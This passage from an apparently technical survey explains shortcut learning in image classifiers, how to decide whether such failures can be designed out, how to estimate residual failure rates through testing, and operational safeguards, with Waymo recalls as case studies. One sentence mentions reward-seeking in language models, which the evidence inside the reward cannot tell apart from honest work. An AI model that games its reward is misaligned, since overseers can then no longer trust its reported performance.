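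*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) also describes the reverse experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features from the training images. Networks trained on the edited images were less vulnerable to adversarial examples but also less accurate on natural images. *Ignition Phase* (2025) calls such a drop in accuracy common in adversarial training, which teaches a network the correct labels of adversarial examples.

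*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), however, argues that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights and use no pattern in the data. Removing such a blind spot need not reduce accuracy. The useful patterns may also be less alien to people than Ilyas and colleagues suggest. In an experiment that *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* discusses, people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, and for most images their accuracy was well above chance.

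### Suppressing one shortcut and strengthening another

Photographs often contain several spurious cues that a model can use as shortcuts. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Zhiheng Li and colleagues found that mitigating one shortcut increases a model's dependence on others, according to the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024).

Log-odds show how this can happen. Suppose the original cow and camel photographs also contain either a milk churn or a saddle, that this object matches the animal 95% of the time, and that all three cues err independently. The background and the object then each contribute 2.94 to the log-odds, and shape contributes 2.20. When the background is right and the object is wrong, their contributions cancel, so the best predictor relies on shape and is right 90% of the time. If an engineer then rebalances the data by background, the background's contribution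 falls to zero and the object outweighs shape. Accuracy on these photographs falls from 90% to 0%. On photographs with the wrong background and the right object, accuracy rises from 90% to 100%, so testing only on those would make the fix look completely successful.

Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to study this problem. According to *ExMap* (2024), it has 8,000 images of city and country cars, each with a background and a second object that are also typical of the city or the country. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) adds that the object's type matches the car's 95% of the time. If the background matches equally often and independently, both disagree with the car in only 20 of the 8,000 images.

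*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) compares several repairs on UrbanCars. The first and last columns of the table give accuracy in per cent. The middle columns give the change, in percentage points, when one or both cues are wrong.

| Method | Usual mix | Background wrong | Object wrong | Both wrong | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.5 | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 | 20.0 |
| Sebra | 91.9 | −3.8 | −14.8 | −23.2 | 60.3 |
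| ShortcutProbe | 94.3 | −3.1 | −3.3 | −2.9 | 88.5 |
| Peel | 97.3 | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 | 94.1 |

After ordinary training, the network does fairly well when one cue is wrong, because the other still helps, but fails when both are wrong. Sebra shows the Whac-A-Mole pattern, with a smaller background gap and a larger object gap. The evidence for this is weak, though, because Sebra's object gap varied widely over three training runs (±8 points). Peel, here using a hand-written list of cues, nearly closed both gaps and lost only 1.2 points on the usual mix. Swapping the background alone changed 1.0% of answers after Peel, compared with 22.9% after ordinary training.

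Having several shortcuts is therefore a reason to give up only when engineers' list of them is incomplete and new cues keep turning up, as happened with the networks that "predicted" beer drinking from knee X-rays. A strong cue can also hide a weaker one. *MiMu* (2025) tested networks on photographs with added watermarks and found that they relied heavily on the background and only weakly on the watermark. A weak cue may matter more once the strong one is gone, so engineers should measure the remaining cues again after each repair.

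### Whether larger models and more varied data are enough

Some researchers expect most of these failures to fade as models and data sets grow. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) describes a 2024 hypothesis from Huh and colleagues that networks trained on large, diverse data tend to converge on the same internal representations, while those trained on smaller, less representative data keep their own blind spots. If only one account of the world fits enough varied examples, few shortcuts should remain. Mineault notes that the hypothesis is controversial.

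Some evidence supports the optimistic view that these failures can be designed out. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that more advanced networks had narrowed the gap with people on distorted images, although Fel and colleagues argued in 2022 that the most accurate networks were becoming less like people. Changing the kind of training data can have a large effect. In *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception in models*, Lee, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that networks fine-tuned on face photographs had almost no success recognising faces by geometry alone, while networks fine-tuned on textureless faces readily handled textured ones. Doshi (2025) found that standard networks do not join fragments into a contour as people do, but can learn to with fine-tuning. They needed no feedback connections, although it helped if successive layers took in gradually larger areas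 of the image.

The most recent large comparison, published by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues in *iScience* in September 2026, is less encouraging. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that they tested people and more than 200 networks, with widely varying designs and training, on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, or filled the picture with many small objects, which kept the detail but destroyed the overall outline. No network fully matched the human pattern across all conditions, and the networks consistently did worse than people when only the silhouette identified the object.

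*200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) reports a study's argument that the problem is structural and not one of data or scale. A comparison of existing networks can't establish that. It shows that the scale and variety tried so far have not removed the failure, but not that other training would fail too. Voss also gives standard training on large image collections as the leading explanation, and lists synthetic images and 3D models, which are both changes to the data, among the possible remedies.

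*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* tested five top-performing networks on images that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another. The networks classified the images by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%, so they did not ignore shape. People told to go by shape were right in 87% of trials. The tasks differed because the networks received no such instruction, but even their shape and texture figures together come to only 62%.

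Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that convolutional networks favour texture because of their design and that more data will not fix this. In the main experiment, every square in the training images had a striped texture and every circle a dotted one, so either shape or texture was enough to classify them. All the networks learned the task, but their answers followed the texture when Kayyam swapped it. The experiment therefore shows that networks rely on texture when either cue works, not that they are unable to learn shape from images that require it. Networks without convolutions also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation. Design has some influence, since a network with fewer active neurons relied more on shape, but this gain did not carry over to textured digits and clothing.

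More varied data can solve the problem if it includes cases where the cue and the label disagree, but more of the same data cannot.

### When the reliable cue is an effect

People often sum up these failures by saying that a model learned a correlation and not a cause, but this can mislead as the diagnosis of a particular failure. Pneumonia causes the cloudy patch on a chest X-ray, so a model that could use only the causes of the disease would have to ignore the X-ray. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) makes the broader claim that generalising well to changed conditions requires an underlying causal model, and lists "lack of causality" among the characteristics that make AI systems risky.

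The decision depends on whether the link between the disease and the cue will stay the same. Suppose a patch appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others, so that it adds ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.08 to the log-odds of pneumonia. One hospital also puts a marker on 95% of X-rays from sick patients and 5% of the rest, which adds 2.94. A second hospital may use the marker the other way round, where it would add −2.94. The patch still adds 2.08 there as long as the disease affects lungs in the same way.

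The probability of disease given a patch still depends on how common the disease is. If half the patients have pneumonia, a patient with a patch has an 89% probability of having it. If only 5% do, the log-odds start at −2.94, the patch raises them to −0.86, and the probability is 30%. Applied strictly, Invariant Risk Minimization would reject the patch, because the best classifier differs between the two hospitals. Yet the patch is a genuine sign of the disease, and an engineer can easily correct the model by changing one constant to reflect how common the disease is, even though the model uses no cause of the disease.

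### Three verdicts

An engineer can reach a verdict by asking three questions in order:

1. **Does the input contain enough information to give the right answer?** If cases with the same input can have different right answers, the failure is not removable in principle. Patients can test positive for COVID-19 with clear lungs, for example. If 20% of infected patients have X-rays that look exactly like those of healthy people, no model can detect more than 80% of infected patients without also flagging those healthy people. A larger network will not help, but a laboratory test will, so this verdict applies only to a particular input and task.
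2. **Do the data separate the cue from the label?** If no example combines the cue with the opposite label, or there are so few that every repair ends in memorisation, the failure is not removable with present data. The engineer should record which examples are missing and what it would take to collect them.
3. **Does the best repair lower accuracy where the association still holds?** If it does, the failure is removable at a cost. The engineer should state the cost and the mix of cases at which the repair pays for itself. If it doesn't, the team can simply make the repair.

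People can recognise the same silhouettes that models struggle with, so this weakness should not be classed as "not removable in principle". Repeated failures of existing methods don't justify that label either, because a new method may succeed. Reward-seeking in language models is closer to "not removable with present data", because the evidence needed to tell it apart from honest work has to come from outside the reward.

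Deciding that a failure cannot be designed out can also affect legal liability. Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe a doctrine, found mainly in US law, under which a producer can be liable if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided or limited a foreseeable risk. A developer who rejects a repair as too costly should therefore keep the figures behind that decision.

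## Estimating how often the remaining failure will occur

Once a team decides it cannot design a failure out, it needs to estimate how often the failure will occur in use. That rate depends on both the model and the cases it handles.

### The acceptance condition and its stand-in

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, starts from a guarantee that must hold whenever certain assumptions hold. For a pneumonia detector, the assumptions might be that the image is a frontal chest X-ray of an adult, and the guarantee might be that the detector gives the right diagnosis. The requirement is then

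for every input i: if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds

Here A stands for the assumptions, M(i) is the system's output and G is the guarantee. Nobody can prove this for every possible X-ray, and a model with a residual failure violates it. Burton therefore uses a weaker condition that tolerates some failures:

(total probability of the inputs that satisfy both A and G) ÷ (total probability of the inputs that satisfy A) ≥ AC

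The probabilities describe how often each input occurs in the operating domain, the conditions under which the developers intend the system to work. AC is the lowest acceptable probability of success. If AC is 98%, the acceptance criterion is a 2% probability of failure, above which nobody may use the system.

Since nobody knows these probabilities exactly, engineers use a measured failure rate instead:

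λ = (number of test inputs that satisfy A but violate G) ÷ (number of test inputs that satisfy A)

They then check whether 1 − λ exceeds AC. This calculation weights all test inputs equally, but the acceptance condition weights inputs by how often they occur in use. The two agree if the test has the same mix of cases as the operating domain, or if every input is equally likely to cause a failure. Burton rules out the second for learned models because their failures depend on triggering conditions, which are circumstances in the input that expose a weakness. A test with too few of these conditions makes the system look safer than it is.

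### Weighting the known failures

Suppose the detector relies on a marker that a hospital usually puts on the X-rays of sick patients. It is wrong on 90% of the X-rays where the marker and the disease conflict, and on 0.5% of the others. Its overall failure rate is

sum over groups of (share of cases in the group × error rate in the group)

| Share of conflicting cases | Failures from conflicts | Failures from other cases | Overall rate |
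|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90% | 0.50% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 9.00% | 0.45% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 45.00% | 0.25% | 45.3% |

The model is the same in all three rows. With an acceptance criterion of 2%, it passes if conflicts make up 1% of cases and fails if they make up 10%, with the cutoff at about 1.7%. A test set balanced between the groups would give the figure in the last row. Such a set is useful for measuring the error in each group, but its average error does not predict how often the model will fail in use.

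Engineers can estimate the shares and the error rates from different data. They can measure the error rate on conflicts by deliberately collecting such cases. If the detector gets 90 of 100 wrong, the standard error is three percentage points, which changes the overall rate by only 0.3 points when conflicts make up 10% of cases. Uncertainty about the share often matters more. If the share could be from 5% to 15%, the overall rate could be from 5.0% to 13.9%. The share can also change after release, so operators need to monitor it.

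In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues apply the same sum to smaller groups, which they call cells. They divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same right answer. They estimate what share of the system's use falls in each cell and test random points in the cell to find its error rate. They then multiply each cell's share by its error rate, add up the results, and combine the uncertainties into an upper bound.

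On an artificial problem with two-dimensional inputs and 62,500 cells, the method estimated a failure rate of 0.49%, while the error on the test set was 1.8%. With sparser training data, the figures were 0.83% and 8.0%. Part of the gap may come from how the method labels cells that contain no data. It uses the majority vote of the model's own answers, which assumes that the model does better than random guessing in every cell. A model that relies on a shortcut can violate this assumption. If it gets 90% of the points in a cell wrong, the vote gives the cell the wrong label, and the method records an error of 10% instead of 90%. The conflicting cases therefore need labels from another source.

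Images have too many cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues sample cells around existing images. Their basic method also assumes that the available data have the same mix of cases as the system meets in use. They acknowledge that this may not hold, since developers often balance their training data.

### When a test produces no failures

A test without failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a result 5% of the time satisfies

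(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 independent, representative trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the 3 becomes 4.74, and the team needs about 47,000 trials in total.

Engineers call this a bound at 95% confidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that if the true rate were higher than the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound.

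The bound also applies only to the mix of cases in the test. If conflicts make up 1% of the 30,000 trials, the test contains about 300 of them, and 300 successes support only a failure rate below 1% for conflicts. At a clinic where conflicts make up 10% of cases, failures on conflicts alone could then reach 1 in 1,000 cases, ten times the bound from the full test.

### Trials that are not independent

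If 30,000 frames of video come from 100 drives, and the conditions on a drive cause either all of its frames to fail or none, the team has only 100 independent trials and a bound of 3%. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count each decision by a car's safety monitor as one trial. They note that successive decisions may depend on each other, so independence is at best an approximation.

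*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes this dependence with a second unknown, Λ, the probability that a run of the software fails when the previous run has just failed. If each result depends only on the one before it, failures come in streaks with an average length of 1/(1 − Λ). For the same overall rate, longer streaks mean fewer of them, so a test is more likely to miss them all. The bound becomes approximately

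3 ÷ [n × (1 − Λ)]

With Λ at 0.9, the average streak is ten failures long, and a team needs about 300,000 trials instead of 30,000.

Test cases also stop being independent of a model when engineers adjust the model until it passes them, so the engineers need new cases before they can apply the bound.

### Triggering conditions nobody has found yet

Group weights cover only the groups that engineers know about. To estimate how much they have missed, they can use a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited largely to Alan Turing. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details. The Good–Turing estimate is

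probability that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (number of observations)

Suppose a trial of 100,000 cases produces 400 failures. Engineers trace each failure to a triggering condition and find 12 conditions that occurred exactly once. The estimated probability that the next case will fail because of an undiscovered condition is 12/100,000, or 0.012%. Dividing 12 by the 400 failures instead gives an estimate that about 3% of future failures will come from undiscovered conditions.

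*Forking* (2026) uses an identity to show why this works. A condition with probability p stays unseen through n independent cases with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the expected total probability of all unseen conditions is the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over the conditions. In n + 1 cases, a condition occurs exactly once with probability (n + 1) × p(1 − p)ⁿ, because it can occur in any one of the n + 1 cases and must be absent from the other n. Adding these probabilities over the conditions gives the expected number of conditions seen exactly once, and dividing that number by n + 1 gives the expected total probability of the conditions unseen after n cases. For a large trial, the difference between n and n + 1 is negligible.

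The Good–Turing estimate requires cases drawn independently from a fixed mix of conditions, but no assumption about how common each condition is. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) warns that the estimate varies a lot when the sample is small. After a single observation, it is always 100%.

The estimate also depends on what counts as one condition. Engineers who treat "poor light" as one condition may have no conditions that they have seen only once, but they may have several if they separate dusk, fog and glare. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows a similar effect with recordings from wearable motion sensors. The share of use that fell in poorly covered conditions rose when 14 activities were divided into 44 combinations of activity and sensor tilt, and rose again with 78 combinations that also included the intensity of movement.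 With a still finer division, about 95% of use fell in conditions with fewer than five examples.

Pal and colleagues present this as a Good–Turing framework, but they calculated the results from observed frequencies, which assign zero probability to any condition that never occurred. The 95% therefore measures how thinly the data cover the conditions that did occur. The public recordings they used came from only two people, and each five-second recording overlapped the next by half, so the recordings were not independent.

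Two systems with the same failure rate can differ greatly in how much testing and repair will help. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 cases. The first has ten triggering conditions, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, while the second has 10,000 conditions, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million. A trial of 100,000 cases should produce about 100 failures on either system. On the first, it would almost certainly reveal all ten conditions, and repairing them would remove the problem. On the second, nearly every failure would come from a different condition, and repairing all the conditions revealed would lower the failure rate by only about 1%. The Good–Turing estimate is close to zero for the first system and close to 1 in 1,000 for the second. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that driving may resemble the second system, in which case finding enough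 of the unknown hazards could cost too much to be feasible.

### Counting evidence from before the test

The 3/n bound doesn't use anything engineers knew before the test, such as how similar systems had performed. Bayesian inference can use this knowledge, but it normally requires a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people could justify one in full. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives a more realistic example of what an assessor might believe: "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³". Many priors fit such a statement, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test.

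Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at most 1 in 10,000. For a test without failures, the worst prior puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000. It puts the remaining 10% just above 1 in 10,000, where an unacceptable system has the best chance of passing. After n successes, the odds in favour of the claim are

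(0.90 ÷ 0.10) × [(1 − 0.00001) ÷ (1 − 0.0001)]ⁿ

The odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, which takes about 8,300 trials. The table shows how the number of trials needed changes with the assessor's initial confidence.

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Successes needed for 95% confidence in at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
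| 90% | 8,300 |

An assessor who starts at 50% confidence needs more trials than the 30,000 from the 3/n bound, so the method saves work only for someone who starts with good evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that the method could make testing self-driving cars feasible if initial confidence is fairly high. But that confidence needs its own justification, and high accuracy on a shuffled test set is not enough.

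Suppose the assessor in the last row also rules out failure rates below one in a million. A single failure in the test then raises the number of trials needed from 8,300 to about 54,000. Under the worst prior, a good system would now have a failure rate of one in a million, so the observed failure is strong evidence that the system is not good.

Salako and Muhammad show that confidence after a failure can also depend on whether the type of failure was recorded. They consider a safety monitor that can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. Their assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor meets its target, reaches 95% after a long run of successes, and then sees one failure. If the log omits the type of failure, a finite number of further successes restores the 95%. If the log shows a missed danger, the same initial beliefs can reduce the assessor's confidence to zero, and no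 number of successes will restore it. This happens because those beliefs allow for a monitor that meets its target and never misses a danger, which the observed failure rules out. The assessor can avoid losing all confidence by justifying a minimum probability for each type of failure.

### Rates too low to test

Some systems need failure rates far below 1 in 10,000. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot establish such rates. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is 10 billion hours, so testing one unit would take more than a million years on average to produce a failure. With 10,000 units running at once, it would still take 114 years.

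Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six successive versions. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. These calculations assume that the failure probability stays constant, and Butler and Finelli note that even more testing would be needed if it changed. A learned model's failure probability changes whenever the mix of cases shifts.

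Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion and explained why progress slows down. The faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In one command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures achieved after 40 failures, and 70 times the average achieved after 130. They also warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, so engineers need a long run without failures to confirm that the repaired program is at least as reliable as before. Retraining a network makes this problem worse, because it can change every weight at once.

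### Replies to the argument

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say they never set a limit on the failure probability that can be demonstrated, although other engineers have often cited the 1993 paper as proof that nobody can demonstrate one below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The failure probability that testing can support depends on the system and the available evidence, and faster computers now allow far more simulated testing. Doubts about the simulator, and about the program that judges whether each answer is right, then matter more than the number of trials. Littlewood and Strigini also disagree with respected practitioners who reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether, because uncertainty about a system remains even when people decline to quantify it.

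Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, questions the need for ultra-reliable software, but accepts that the failure-rate bounds from testing are not low enough for aircraft electronics.

Engineers can also test the parts of a system separately. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assessed a system that drives in motorway traffic jams. In a simplified example, a car brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses the pedestrian zero times, the second once and the third twice. Allowing for the limited data, their estimated failure probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. To reach the same estimate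 by testing the car as a whole, engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, 100 times as many.

The saving depends on independence, which Werling and colleagues assume in this first analysis because the sensors are a camera, a laser scanner and a radar. If a rare kind of weather, present in 1 of 10,000 encounters, blinds two of them at once, the true failure probability is about ten times the estimate. Yet 1,000 encounters have a 90% chance of including no such weather. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to running several separately written programs side by side. The objection applies even more clearly to networks trained on the same data, which can all learn the same shortcut.

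### What driving data can establish

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published one of the largest records of a learned system in use. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.01 crashes involving a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. In total, they had about three such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The true rate is uncertain with only three crashes, but a 95% interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles, far below the human rate.

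The comparison depends on the mix of driving, just as the detector's failure rate depends on the share of conflicts. The human rate for these crashes is 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco, so Waymo weights the human figures by where its cars drive. The comparison leaves out motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

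The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently studied about 50 million of the earlier miles. It found that Waymo's robotaxis had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, the robotaxis crashed at a higher rate than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026).

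These results are strong evidence about the miles driven, but they don't refute the 1993 argument. Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit for airliners of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. At an average speed of 20 miles per hour, human drivers have about 4 serious crashes per million hours, roughly 4,000 times that limit. Most of the evidence also came only after the cars were on the road, and Waymo uses other methods to decide whether a new version is ready for release. Estimating the rates of rarer outcomes takes still more driving. By the 3/n rule, an event that never happened in 271.3 million miles could still have a rate of up to 1.1 per 100 million miles.

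## Limiting exposure and checking in use whether a fix has held

The failure rate depends on which cases a system handles, so operators can lower it without changing the model. They can keep the system away from conditions that trigger the failure, reject unfamiliar inputs, let the model return no answer, or run a second model beside it. After a repair, they have to check whether the failure has become rarer in use.

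### Restricting the operating domain

Engineers restrict the operating domain by requiring the system not to run, or to stop, when a known triggering condition holds. The system must be able to detect that condition without already having the right answer. An exclusion for cows on sand does not work if the model cannot identify the cow. Engineers can exclude all images with sand instead, but in the original collection that means rejecting 1,000 of the 2,000 photographs, including 950 of camels, to avoid mistakes on 50 of cows.

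Recognition also has to be reliable. The pneumonia detector in the earlier example was wrong on 90% of X-rays where the marker and the disease conflicted, and on 0.5% of the others. Suppose that conflicts make up 10% of cases, that most of them come from clinics on a list, and that excluding those clinics removes a share r of the conflicts and nothing else. The failure rate on the remaining X-rays is

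(0.10 × (1 − r) × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.005) ÷ (1 − 0.10 × r)

If r is 80%, the rate is 2.4%, which is still above an acceptance criterion of 2%. The exclusion has to catch about 85% of the conflicts for the detector to pass.

Recognising a condition in time can be hard. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather-based controls and changes to its cars' maps to exclude places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It described these measures in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo called the exclusion an interim remedy.

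A month later, cars in Atlanta still drove into floodwater. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the flooding came before the National Weather Service had sent a flash flood advisory, though such alerts are only one of its inputs. One passenger's car got stuck three times on a single trip, according to AJC (2026). Waymo then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. San Antonio had been closed since late April. A whole city is much easier to recognise than a flooded lane, but excluding it removes far more service.

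Waymo's cars had similar trouble with roadworks. In April 2026, the company reviewed six events in Phoenix in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on freeways. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learn of closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software either failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June.

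In November, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and days later Waymo issued two more recalls, one of them over closed freeway lanes (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). California's motor vehicle department cited three cars that had entered construction zones near Burlingame (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). The entries into construction zones are evidence against the June software only if they happened after it was installed, and the register does not show whether they did.

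### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

An exclusion covers only the conditions someone has listed. Engineers try to catch unlisted conditions with an out-of-distribution detector, which scores each input for unfamiliarity and rejects any that score above a threshold. They often set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary inputs are accepted.

The simplest score is the model's highest class probability, with a low value taken as a sign of unfamiliarity. The energy score uses the raw outputs z₁ to zₖ that the network computes for its k classes before it turns them into probabilities:

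energy = −ln(e^z₁ + … + e^zₖ)

The energy is high when no class has a high output. Other detectors measure how far the input's internal features are from those of the training examples.

Ordinary training does little to help these detectors. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) explains that models trained only to minimise average error are known to be overconfident on data from outside the training distribution. Du's methods therefore train a model both to answer accurately on familiar data and to handle all other data reliably. Several of them generate artificial outliers for this training.

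A cow on a beach is hardly an outlier, because cows and sand are both common in the training set and only their combination is rare. A model that classifies by background will label the cow a camel with 95% confidence, the same confidence it gives a real camel on sand, so no confidence threshold can separate the two.

A distance score can do better if the network still represents shape. Let s be +1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's, and let b be +1 for grass and −1 for sand. If the shape is always readable and the background matches it 95% of the time, the correlation ρ between s and b is 0.9. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the average training example, which takes this correlation into account, is

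(s² + b² − 2ρsb) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

This comes to about 1 for a cow on grass and 20 for a cow on sand. A detector that checked each feature separately would give both photographs the same score. Any detector would do the same if the network had discarded shape, because a cow on sand would then have the same features as a camel on sand.

In one test in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2022) used landscapes with no bird in them, which a network trained on Waterbirds should reject. Detection became much worse as the correlation between background and bird in the training data grew stronger. Because the images contained no bird, the experiment does not measure how often detectors miss rare combinations. The explanation is similar, though, because the detector depends on a network that treats the background as evidence for a class.

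If so, repairing the network should also improve the detector. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhang and Ranganath (2023) trained classifiers on data in which they had broken the link between background and label. They also made the classifiers' features independent of the background. Detectors built on these classifiers were better at rejecting unknown objects against familiar backgrounds. But this method, like most of the repairs, requires knowing which cue is spurious.

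Operators also have to deal with false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 30% of the conflicting X-rays and 5% of the others, and conflicts make up 1% of cases. Out of 10,000 X-rays, it flags 30 conflicts and 495 ordinary images. Staff who check all 525 will find a conflict in fewer than 6% of them, and the detector will miss the other 70 conflicts.

### Letting the model abstain

A model can also decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold and leave the case to a person, which is called selective classification. This raises average accuracy if the model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. A model that relies on a shortcut can show this tendency on average but not in the group of cases where the shortcut fails.

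An example's margin is the log-odds that the model gives to the right answer. A positive margin means that the model is right, and a large negative one means that it is confidently wrong. Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, centred on 3 for the common group and on −1 for a rare group that makes up 5% of cases. The model answers only if its log-odds for either answer exceed 2, a confidence of 88%.

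| | Common group | Rare group | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the model always answers | 93% | 31% | 90% |
| Share of cases it answers with the threshold | 70% | 38% | 68% |
| Accuracy on those answers | 99% | 18% | 97% |

Average accuracy on the cases the model answers rises by seven points, but accuracy on the rare group falls from 31% to 18%. Abstention still prevents harm in that group, because wrong answers fall from 69 to 31 in every 100 cases. But right answers fall from 31 to 7, so a larger share of the answers given are wrong, and they will mislead users who trust an answer because the model did not abstain.

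In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) found on five image and text data sets that abstention could raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups, especially where the data contained spurious correlations. On some groups, accuracy fell as the model abstained more. They also proved that when margins have a symmetric distribution like the bell curve, stricter thresholds raise accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and lower it for one that starts below.

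Their remedy was to repair the model first. Training with Group DRO made accuracy similar across groups, and abstention then raised accuracy in every group. In the example, a repair that moved the centre of the rare group's margins from −1 to 1 would raise that group's accuracy to 69% without abstention and to 82% with it. Abstention can therefore usefully supplement a repair, but it is a poor substitute for one. Engineers should choose the abstention threshold by checking the accuracy of the remaining answers in each group, which requires labelled rare cases.

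A person also has to handle the cases the model declines, about a third of the total at this threshold, and that person makes mistakes too.

### Backup models

Another common safeguard is a second model that checks the first, with an alarm or a safe stop if they disagree. If two models each fail on 0.9% of cases and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.0081% of cases, or about 1 in 12,000.

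The two models' errors are unlikely to be independent if both learned from the same data. Suppose conflicts make up 1% of cases, each model gets 90% of them wrong, and these account for its entire 0.9% error rate. Even if the models' errors are independent within the conflicts, both are wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 × 1% = 0.81% of all cases, 100 times as many as the first calculation gives. In a yes-or-no task, two wrong answers are always the same, so the models agree and no alarm goes off.

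People who work separately can also produce overlapping failures. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had 27 programs written independently to the same specification and ran each on a million test inputs. On 1,255 of those inputs, at least two programs failed, and as many as eight failed on a single input. Independent failures would have overlapped far less.

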